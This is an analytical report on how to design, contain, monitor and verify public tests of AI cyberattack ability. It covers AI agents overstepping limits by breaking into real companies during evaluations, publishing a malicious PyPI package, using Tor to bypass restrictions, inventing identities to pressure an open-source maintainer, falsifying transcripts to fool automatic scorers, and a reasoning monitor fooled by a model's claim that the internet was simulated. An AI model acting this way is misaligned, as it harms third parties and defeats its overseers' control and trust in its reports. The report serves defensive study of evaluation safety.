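Hacktron's researchers knew whose systems they were entering. Anthropic's staff took months to discover that Claude had broken into real organisations during tests.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude attacked three organisations across six of those runs. All six were capture-the-flag exercises in environments that Irregular had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access and did not limit where it could look for the flag.

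In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company and broke in, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. This happened in four runs. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in each run that the system was real, but that never led it to stop.

Mythos 5 read instructions telling the fictional company's developers to install a software package that did not exist, so it created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would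 be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated.

The third model, a research prototype, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that its first review had missed. They included a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found no other case as serious. METR has agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's transcripts and employees.

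Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept writing that the internet was a simulation. It now thinks it relied too much on what Claude wrote. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and made it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research prototype may have stopped by luck, since it carried on in most of its reruns. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

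The explanation that Claude had mistaken real systems for practice ones was too generous, at least for Mythos 5. Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but assumed, almost without question, that it had permission to attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

### The institute's live-internet runs

AISI, by contrast, intended its agents to have internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also points out this difference.

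AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, compared with one in 35 for Sol. These rates are rough, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

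In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

In some runs, a mistake in AISI's prompt led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within the intended scope. But agents also went out of bounds when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly. Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents the same year.

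AISI's 10 runs in 122 and Anthropic's six in 141,006 don't show that Claude behaves much better in Anthropic's tests, because the two figures cover different sets of runs. All of AISI's agents had internet access and the same two difficult ranges to attack. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have got online, across many kinds of exercise.

### Keeping the agent in scope

The organisers should write down the scope and give it to the agent as well as the lawyers. It should forbid everything not listed and explicitly cover deception of real people. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated a scope. Anthropic thinks a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

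But instructions alone are not enough. Anthropic later built simulated exercises modelled on the incidents, including one whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. In Anthropic's replica of the capture-the-flag task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30% of the time, which is still far too high for a test run next to real systems.

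The network therefore has to enforce the scope even if the agent ignores it. A list of approved destinations is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can think of every place an agent might go. In AISI's test, an agent used the anonymity network Tor to get around some of the restrictions on GitHub. If agents need tools, the organisers can keep copies inside the closed network. They can also give fictional companies addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve for this, so that no real company has the same address. Before the first run, somebody should try to reach the public internet from the agent's machine. That check would probably have caught the mistake in Irregular's environments.

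Even a closed network can fail, as OpenAI's did when its models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The organisers therefore also need someone to watch the runs. Those in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which would have given a live monitor plenty of time to step in. AISI's monitoring was useful but insufficient. Its agents began to misbehave on 25 July, but the institute noticed only on 28 July, when its general security systems detected unusual traffic. It then stopped every run within an hour.

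The monitor, whether a person or a program, should judge the agent's actions, not its explanations of them. Anthropic tested a monitoring system that reads a model's reasoning after the run. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the internet was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

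The person monitoring a run also needs the authority to stop it without asking anyone who wants it to succeed. A critic of OpenAI quoted in SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* complained that the company did not watch its models closely enough to "pull the plug". In a public challenge, the referee is a better choice for this role than the organiser, who may have promised an audience a result.

The agent should also have an easy way to report that it can't finish the task within the rules and to end the run. In the January incident, according to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

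Before the test, the organisers should also have named contacts at the target's owner, its cloud host, any supplier in scope and the model's developer, each able to respond whenever the agent is running. They can't arrange contacts in advance at companies the agent hits unexpectedly, but they can commit to finding the right people and telling them quickly. Anthropic took three days to start notifying the organisations in its first three incidents, and one of them was hard to reach. The other two had not noticed the attacks, so without Anthropic's message they might never have known to change their passwords.

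Developers need to be told promptly too, because they may be running the same model elsewhere. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August, according to OpenAI, which has since called for clearer notification and escalation procedures. AISI may have needed the time to work out which models were involved. A public test could avoid this delay by requiring a first notice within 24 hours, even if it contains little more than the time, the system affected and a telephone number.

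### Does this make the test unrealistic?

Real attackers use the internet to look up documentation, download tools, write to employees and compromise suppliers. An agent in a sealed network can do little of this, so a failure there may understate what it could do with internet access. Anthropic acknowledges that the field still has to work out how to weigh the realism of that access against the risk.

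Organisers can recover much of the realism without affecting people outside the test. They can copy the documentation and tools into the network, run a private software registry, and hire people to play the employees and suppliers. AISI moved in this direction with a study, published in September, of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations. The agents could attempt the same kind of attack without a real maintainer having to stop it.

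But a simulated test may not show how a model would behave on real systems, and better engineering may not fix that. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about using the result to infer how they would behave on the real internet.

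Tight limits may make an agent suspect that it is in a simulation. This does little harm to a test of whether the agent can carry out an attack, provided that it still tries hard. The suspicion may even help, since a model that believes its target is fake has less reason to hold back. But it could spoil a test of whether the agent would attack unasked, because behaviour in an obvious exercise may be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Most public challenges test ability, so tight limits are less of a problem for them.

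Nobody can lawfully test whether an agent could trick an unsuspecting open-source maintainer into accepting malicious code, because the test would require the maintainer's consent, and asking for it would alert them. The closest fair test uses volunteers who know that somebody may try to deceive them in the next few months, but not when or how. If the agent fails to fool them, sceptics can fairly argue that the warning made the volunteers more careful.

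## What makes a target fair and possible to monitor?

A target is fair if a capable attacker could beat it and every attempt faces the same conditions. Organisers must also be able to record what happens without making the attack easier or harder. Closed ranges meet both requirements best. AISI's ranges are the best documented, but they have lacked some of the defences a well-run company would have.

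### Reaching the target and beating it

The agent has to be able to reach the code or system that the test is about. Pavur's server failed this requirement for hours because it offered a page that never ran the vulnerable code. A less obvious case is Cooling Tower, an AISI range that Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it when AISI first tried the model in April 2026. But according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so the failure is weak evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. A second starting position, beyond the IT systems, would have tested that directly.

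Organisers can also make a target too easy to reach. Zero Energy, the hardened network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over in every completed run, had a misconfigured router. Help Net Security reports that an agent could make its connections appear to come from inside the network and reach protected servers without first breaking into the machines on the edge. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute said the models had in effect started from "a position of assumed compromise". The results still show what the models could do once inside the network, but they don't show that the models could have broken in from outside.

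Running a reference solution before the test should expose a target that is impossible to reach. Testers run the known attack from the agent's own starting position, with the agent's tools, and check that it ends with the flag. Running it again at the end can show whether an automatic update has fixed the flaw. A reference solution will not reveal an unintended shortcut like the one in Zero Energy. Testers have to look for those by trying the routes that are supposed to be closed.

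AISI had no reference solution for Zero Energy because it had deliberately not planted a way in. If it had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, nobody could have told whether Sol was too weak or the network was unbeatable. The Astra models' success showed that the network could be beaten, which made Sol's failure much better evidence of Sol's limits.

### Fresh copies and fresh flags

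Every attempt needs its own copy of the target. When GitHub (2021) ran a capture-the-flag contest, it gave each player a private repository (a project on its code-hosting site) and read-only access to it. Of nearly 350 players, 54 solved the challenge, the fastest in 1 hour and 40 minutes. Because the copies were separate, GitHub could keep counting solvers after the first win, and one player's clumsy attack couldn't crash another's copy. Pavur's single shared server allowed only one winner, and other people's traffic caused at least one working attack to fail.

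The organisers should also rebuild the copy before each new attempt, even one by the same agent. Otherwise a later run may benefit from files or accounts that an earlier one left behind, as happened with the GitHub accounts in AISI's live-internet runs.

Copies of the target should be identical in everything that affects difficulty, but each needs its own flag. If every copy holds the same flag, one entrant can pass it to another, or a model may have seen it in training. If the organisers generate a new flag at the start of each run, a correct submission shows that the flag was obtained during that run. Unique flags also expose sharing, because a team that submits the flag from another team's copy can't have found it on its own. The flag should be too long and random to guess, and it shouldn't appear in a backup or an error message that an agent could read without carrying out the attack.

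### Keeping the solution private

Once the solution to a challenge is published, an agent can pass by recalling it or finding it online instead of working out the attack. GitHub explained the solution to its challenge when it announced the results. That was useful to the players, but an agent that beats the same challenge today might already know the answer.

AISI used to adapt public CTF challenges but later moved to its own ranges. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) says AISI switched because the public challenges were unrealistic, too simple for advanced systems and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. The solution to a private range is also less likely to end up in a model's training data.

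Buying a range is quicker than building one. SpecterOps, an American security company that helped AISI build its ranges, advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios in *Cyber Ranges for AI*. But each additional customer could leak the solution, so an organiser who buys a ready-made scenario for a public test should at least ask who else has used it, and with which models.

Even a private target doesn't stay hard for long, as AISI found with Zero Energy. Organisers who want to compare models over several years will probably have to keep replacing their targets and run some models on both the old and new ones to make the results comparable.

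### Outages

A record of whether the target was working prevents people from mistaking a breakdown for a failed attack. A small program outside the target can make an ordinary request every minute and note whether it gets the right answer. If the answers stop, the organisers have to work out why, because an agent that crashes the server with a badly made exploit has failed at that point, but an agent whose server lost power has not had a full attempt.

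GPT-6 Astra's result on Zero Energy depends slightly on this distinction. Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth run short. Leaving that run out seems reasonable, and AISI disclosed the exclusion, so readers who disagree can count the result as 11 out of 12. Organisers should report every run they exclude, with evidence that the agent didn't cause the fault.

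### Watching without helping or hindering

An agent that takes over a machine can usually read, alter or delete the records on it, so the most important sensors belong outside that machine. The organisers can copy all traffic as it crosses the network and immediately send each machine's logs to a separate computer that the agent can't reach. If the target is a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), they can also save copies of its memory and disk from outside. The separate computer needs plenty of storage to avoid the problem with Pavur's small server, which kept overwriting its own web logs.

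Encryption hides the content of traffic from outside sensors, so they may show that two machines communicated but not what one did to the other. On a network such as Zero Energy, which signs or encrypts its internal traffic, the organisers therefore also need records from the machines themselves or the keys to decrypt the traffic afterwards.

Sensors can affect the attack they are supposed to record. A monitoring program might slow the target enough to spoil an exploit that depends on timing. It might also help the agent by leaving a log it can read of which attempts nearly worked, or an account with a weak password. Testers can check for this by running the reference solution several times with the sensors on and several times with them off. If the results differ, the sensors are interfering.

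Another common tool is a decoy credential, a false username and password planted in a file that only an intruder should find. No honest user has a reason to try it, so any attempt is strong evidence that somebody has read the file. A decoy can also hinder the attacker, because an agent that spends two hours on a useless password has less time for the real route. That is fair if the test includes defences and every attempt has the same decoys, since real companies use them too. If the organisers only want to track the agent, they can make each genuine password unique instead. They can then tell which file the agent has read from the password it uses, without slowing it down.

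The agent shouldn't receive any of this information during the run. If it were told that it had passed a milestone, it would know it was on the right route, which a real attacker would have to work out alone.

### The Last Ones

AISI's most widely reported range, The Last Ones, shows how an organiser can record progress as well as success. It simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, split into four subnets, or sections. The agent starts with access to the network and a standard set of security tools. To take data from a protected internal database, it has to explore, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar software operates.

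*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) says the attack has 32 steps in nine milestones. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* says the milestones run from initial reconnaissance to a full takeover of the network. The steps form a chain, so an agent's score is roughly how far it got before it finished, gave up or used up its budget of 100 million tokens.

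AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, an average of less than 40 minutes a step, although some steps are surely much harder than others. AISI has also said that different experts can be faster or slower than the ones it times on its shorter tasks. Because the 20 hours is an estimate, completing the range is not quite the same as beating a person who tried it.

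Claude Opus 4.6 never completed the attack in ten attempts, but got through 16 steps on average. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed, completing it in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave higher figures for both models. GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts, too small a change to mean anything. Mythos Preview succeeded in six, and also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. AISI had received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, so two results under that name describe systems of noticeably different ability.

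Later in the year AISI tested two open models on the range. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. AISI estimates that a run using its full budget costs about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### What milestones add to a pass or fail

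If AISI had recorded only complete attacks, every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero, and the jump to three successes would have looked sudden. The step counts show that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through the chain, which would have warned anyone who took its zero as evidence that AI systems couldn't attack company networks.

Milestones can also show whether an agent is stuck or has run out of budget, which a bare list of failures would not. AISI plots the average number of steps completed against the tokens spent. The Decoder notes that older models such as GPT-4o stop progressing early. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so AISI expects it would have done better with more.

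An average can also hide large differences between runs. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, or about 220 steps in total. Its three complete attacks account for 96 of those steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than a typical run of Opus 4.6. There may be an obstacle somewhere around the middle of the range that Mythos Preview only sometimes overcame, and when it did, it tended to finish. Organisers could let readers check such guesses by publishing the last step reached in every run.

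The step at which an agent stops doesn't explain why it stopped. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that the counts can't show whether such a model lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. The activity log, or another run that starts just after the step that stopped the agent, might show which it was.

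A list of steps also covers only the organisers' route, and an agent that finds a short cut may skip ten steps and still deserve full credit. It is safer to define milestones by what the agent controls, such as its first stolen password, first administrator account or first database access. On a range with no planted route, organisers can define only this sort of milestone beforehand.

### The missing defenders

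The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company's network. AISI says that the range lacks active defenders and defensive tools, and that an agent is not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. An agent can therefore scan every machine and try hundreds of passwords without consequence. For this reason, AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's first results only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

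Irregular's tests of Astra suggest that it matters whether anyone is monitoring the range. Irregular gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol sets of short tasks that each tested one kind of skill. On simulated network attacks, Astra succeeded 100% of the time and Sol 94%. On finding and exploiting flaws, the figures were 100% and 85%. But on evasion, which generally means avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Astra was better than Sol at attacking but hardly better at staying hidden, and a range with nobody watching would not have revealed this.

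Zero Energy, the network of a fictional research company, has stronger defences. It consists of three separately managed parts, for the company's offices, administrators and research. It has single sign-on, a dedicated computer for the most powerful administrator accounts, and endpoint protection software, which looks for malicious activity on each machine. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The agent began with no login credentials and had to recover a scrambled form of the password of the research network's main administrator.

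This was a much harder test. Help Net Security gives median times of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Jakarta Post says GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, presumably in its fastest run.

Zero Energy still had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack, so nobody acted on alerts that would have prompted a response at a real company. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they worked badly on its simulated machines. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh says the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

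He also suggests that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI's range had no forgotten old computers and no employees to make mistakes. It also had none of the cloud services that most companies now depend on, so it is hard to say whether a typical company would be easier or harder to break into. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better harness, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them. That describes the models' ability well enough, but their chances against a company with a good security team could be lower than in the test.

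AISI said in the spring that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy partly meets that goal. The next version will separate its networks better and test two starting positions, one outside and one inside, but AISI has not announced human defenders for it.

Adding human defenders would make repeated runs harder to compare, because the defenders would learn from every round. Defence Cyber Marvel, a British military exercise, shows what a fully defended range involves. In February 2026 it brought together more than 2,500 people from 29 countries and over 5,000 virtual systems, according to Garside's *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*. Defending teams protected their networks from attacking teams, while referees scored the defenders on keeping systems available, detecting and reporting attacks, and restoring what they had lost. Garside's company supplied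 security software for the exercise, which is a reason to discount some of his enthusiasm, but the scoring is sensible. Repeating such an exercise ten times for each model would be too expensive.

An automated defender is more practical because it can respond the same way every time. A simpler option is to record every alert, let the attack continue, and afterwards ask experienced defenders when they would have stepped in. Their answers would be somewhat hypothetical, but would help distinguish an agent that nobody would have noticed from one that set off alarms in its first ten minutes.

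### Other kinds of target

A range is only one way of balancing realism, safety and repeatability.

| Target | Realism | Safety | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed range | Many machines, but a simplified company | High, if it is really closed | High, because organisers can rebuild it |
| Known flaws in real software | Real code, usually one program at a time | High | Very high, but descriptions and repairs are public |
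| Live system | Highest | Lowest, because real people depend on it | Low, because it keeps changing |
| Test copy of a live system | Real configuration, few or no real users | Fairly high, if organisers disconnect it and remove real data | High, if the owner saves the original state |
| Decoy server on the internet | Real attackers, artificial target | Moderate, because intruders may use it against others | Low, because nobody controls who attacks |
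| Local copy with a remote check | Depends on the software, and usually has no defenders | High, while agents stay on the copy | High |

CyberGym, a test set from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, uses known flaws in real open-source software. The agent gets a description of a flaw and the program's unrepaired code, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. A checking program then runs that input on the unrepaired and repaired versions. If only the unrepaired version crashes, the agent has very probably found the right flaw. ExploitGym tests the next stage of an attack, turning a known flaw into a working exploit.

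These sets make it easy to run the same task many times, and the flaws did exist in the old software. But an agent can succeed without finding its way through a network, and its training data may have described the flaw. Irregular avoids the training data problem by testing agents on real products with unreported flaws. It can't always know whether a product is beatable, so failures are harder to interpret.

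A live system contains mistakes made by real people, which are hard to invent. A test copy can keep many of them without putting users at risk. Over two weeks, AISI had several frontier models look for misconfigurations in a staging version of its own research platform, a copy used to try out changes before they go live. This led AISI to find and fix several real problems. For a public test, the owner would need to save a copy of the platform from before the repairs, or the next model would face a more secure target. The owner would also want to fix the live platform before publishing anything.

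Decoy servers, or honeypots, record what real attackers do. Honeypots that recorded attackers using PHP2Shell showed that people were exploiting the flaw outside the laboratory, which no range could have shown. Decoys are much less useful for measuring AI, because the owner sees the requests but not who or what sent them, and attackers who recognise the decoy may leave. A decoy can include hidden text that a language model might obey and an ordinary attack program would ignore, but a model that ignores the text will go unnoticed. Even after confirming an AI attack, the owner would know little about how many others had failed elsewhere.

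### Attack a copy, then prove it remotely

Some contests let entrants run the target on their own computers. *AICA Challenge I*, from CSIRT-MU, the computer security team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, asks entrants to build an agent that can evade detection and breach defences without human help. Entrants install the scenarios themselves and submit their results to a scoreboard. This is cheap for the organisers, but an entrant who controls the whole machine may be able to tamper with the target or the result.

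The MAX Authorization Challenge, which ran from 13 to 29 September 2026, dealt with this by keeping the real secret on a remote service. Entrants downloaded a small program that accepts three commands. A signed list of permissions allows two of them and forbids the third, which reads a secret. The task was to obtain the secret while that command remained forbidden. Entrants could use any AI system or other tool on their own copy, but a technique counted only once they had repeated it on the remote service and submitted the secret it revealed.

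MAX Authorization Challenge's *Rules and Authorization Scope* (2026) forbids entrants from attacking the remote service or letting an agent access it. A person must send any requests by hand, and only to check a technique that already works locally. Under the rules, being able to reach a server does not give entrants permission to test it. This scope is much clearer than those Belshe or Pavur offered, and it gives an agent no legitimate reason to access anyone else's computer. The organisers still have to trust entrants to keep their agents offline.

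The design has drawbacks. An agent can take apart, crash and restart its own copy of the target as often as it likes, which an attacker on a remote system usually can't do. The organisers see this work only if entrants send their logs. A person has to submit the final proof, so the remote service can confirm that a technique works but not whether an AI system devised it. The rules also mention only one hosted secret, so a solver could apparently pass it to a friend.

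It is unclear whether anyone solved the challenge. The rules stated beforehand that if no one did, the conclusion would be "No bypass was demonstrated within the scope and conditions tested," and that this would not prove absolute security.

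## How can outsiders verify that the AI carried out the attack?

To verify that an AI system carried out an attack, outsiders need records from the target, whoever ran the AI system, and the model's provider, and those records have to agree. A recovered flag is much weaker evidence, because a person could have submitted it or the agent could have obtained it without attacking anything. In the best-documented case, the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, the company soon worked out that an AI agent had attacked it but could not tell whose agent it was.

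### Four facts to prove

The claim "this model broke into that server by itself" has four parts: somebody broke in, the named model did it, people gave it no more help than the organisers declared, and it used a route that the rules allowed. KillaBoi's win in the "Steal My Bitcoin" challenge proved that somebody broke in, but not who or what did it.

| Fact | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
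| Somebody broke in | The target's own logs, and a flag unique to that run | An intruder with full control can change the logs |
| The named model did it | The model's transcript, matched to a network capture and to the provider's usage records | The operator usually holds the transcript and could edit it |
| People gave only the declared help | A record of everything that people typed or gave to the agent | It can't show help that came before the recording began |
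| The route was permitted | The transcript and the target's logs, read together | A short cheat is easy to miss in a long log |

A transcript records the model's input and output, including its tool calls, which are the commands it sent to the harness to run. A network capture is a copy of the traffic between machines. Usage records are the provider's list of the requests it handled, normally with the account, model version, time and number of tokens for each.

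Outsiders can compare separate records of the same command. If a transcript contains a command sent at 14:03:07, the network capture should show it leaving the agent's machine a moment later, the target's log should show it arriving, and the provider's records should show that the named model had just produced text for that account. To fake this, a cheat would have to alter records that several people hold. If the target received a command that appears nowhere in the model's output, a person or another program probably sent it.

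Human help is the hardest of the four to check, because the organisers have to prove that something did not happen. An expert could hide a finished exploit among the harness's files before the test starts, and the transcript would then appear to show the agent discovering it. The referee should keep a copy of the harness from the start of the test or, better still, run the agent on a machine that the agent's builders can't reach.

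Providers have no usage records for an open model that somebody runs on their own computer, so the referee has to run the model or at least watch it run.

### Clocks and hashes

Investigators can match the records by time only if the clocks agree or the difference between them is known. If the target's clock is two minutes slow, its log may show the theft happening before the command that caused it. Organisers can set every machine from the same time source, and the referee can record any remaining difference between the clocks at the start and end of the run.

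A published hash, a short fingerprint of a file, lets outsiders check that nobody has altered a log since the hash was published. The organisers can post the hash as soon as the run ends, somewhere they can't edit it. Anyone who later receives the log can calculate its hash and compare the two. Changing even one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash under SHA-256, a common method.

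For a run that lasts days, it is better to publish a hash of the log every few minutes and to include the previous hash in the data for each new one. The hashes then form a chain, so if somebody removes an hour from the middle of the log, every later hash computed from it will differ from the published one.

However, a hash only proves that the file has not changed since the hash was published. If an agent writes a false entry before then, the hash won't reveal it, so the organisers still need sensors that the agent can't reach. They should also announce each run when it begins. Otherwise they could publish hashes for twenty runs and release only the three most impressive logs.

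### How OpenAI came to identify its own models

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an autonomous agent had broken into part of the company's production systems. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events but still did not know whether the agent used a jailbroken commercial model or an open model without safeguards.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later, more detailed timeline. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions spanning four and a half days. It reconstructed them from logs the agent had left on an outside machine and matched them to its own platform's records. The average pace, about one action every 22 seconds, suggests automation, but an ordinary script can work much faster, and the pace alone doesn't rule out a person directing the agent.

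On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, but staff did not at first connect this with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers.

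The match is strong evidence because both companies had the same details before they compared notes. Credentials are long and hard to guess, so two unrelated intruders are very unlikely to have left the same ones in the same place. But the match connected the attack only to OpenAI's research systems. Anyone outside OpenAI needed its internal records to learn which models had carried out the attack.

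OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had been testing them on the ExploitGym tasks. The admission was embarrassing, which makes it more believable. A developer in a public contest might welcome credit for a spectacular attack, so its word alone should count for less.

OpenAI had the records that identified the attacker for about a week before anyone there linked them to the attack. Organisers of a planned test can avoid such a delay by sending all of the agent's traffic through one declared internet address and giving the referee a list of the runs with their start times. If the test includes defenders, only the referee should know the address, because defenders who knew it could block it.

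### The demand for full traces

Others in the industry wanted more detail than OpenAI's summary gave. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face breach happened* (Forlini, 2026) reports that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, asked for a detailed transcript. He wanted to know whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking or whether its aims had drifted as it passed work to other agents. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also asked for far more detail. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

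On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency" (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*). According to TechSpot, he wanted complete traces of what the models did and which systems they accessed, so that researchers would not have to rely on a company's summary.

METR, the independent evaluator, proposed sending in outside investigators. According to The Decoder, METR wanted them to establish which models had taken part, which safeguards were on, how the agents reasoned, whether they deceived anyone, and what in the models' training had caused the behaviour. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

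### What METR and Redwood Research could establish

OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models.

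OpenAI gave outside reviewers about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and a copy of an improvised message board. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigators have good evidence about which models took part. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded from this that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, although the investigators could not rule out that other models contributed a small amount.

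There was also some evidence about human help. The agents' original instructions were to attack a practice target using one specified flaw, and many agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. But the agents took assignments from one another, so a log of human messages alone would not have shown why a particular agent joined in. In a test with several agents, the organisers therefore also need to record what the agents tell each other.

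Much of the remaining uncertainty came from the records. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity.

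The agents themselves had falsified some of the records. In at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%, one or more of the recorded commands differed from what had run. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests that seem intended to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed more convincing ones. An honest operator can therefore hand over a false transcript without knowing it, which is a good reason to compare transcripts with records the agent can't alter.

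Agents may also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had gained administrator permissions on the system that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the board in any important way, but can't exclude it. If OpenAI had routinely stored hashes of the board somewhere out of the agents' reach, the investigators could have checked whether it had been changed.

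There was also far too much material for the three investigators to read. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and these agents produced well over a thousand pages. Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators noticed no lies, but they were not confident that they would have noticed any. A different developer's model would have been a better choice for at least a second reading.

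OpenAI controlled what the investigators saw, because they could not search its systems themselves and had to ask for data. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their third visit, it gave them a much fuller set, containing every run that matched a search for the message board, and they substantially revised their report. Had they stopped after the two days originally planned, their report would have been less accurate, and readers would have had no easy way to know.

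OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove anything that was not already public. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which left out how much of Hugging Face the agents had compromised, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs would work. For these, outsiders still depend mainly on the two companies. OpenAI says it engaged the security firm CrowdStrike and other outside advisers to validate its key findings. But it hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, an arrangement that doesn't usually lead to a full public report.

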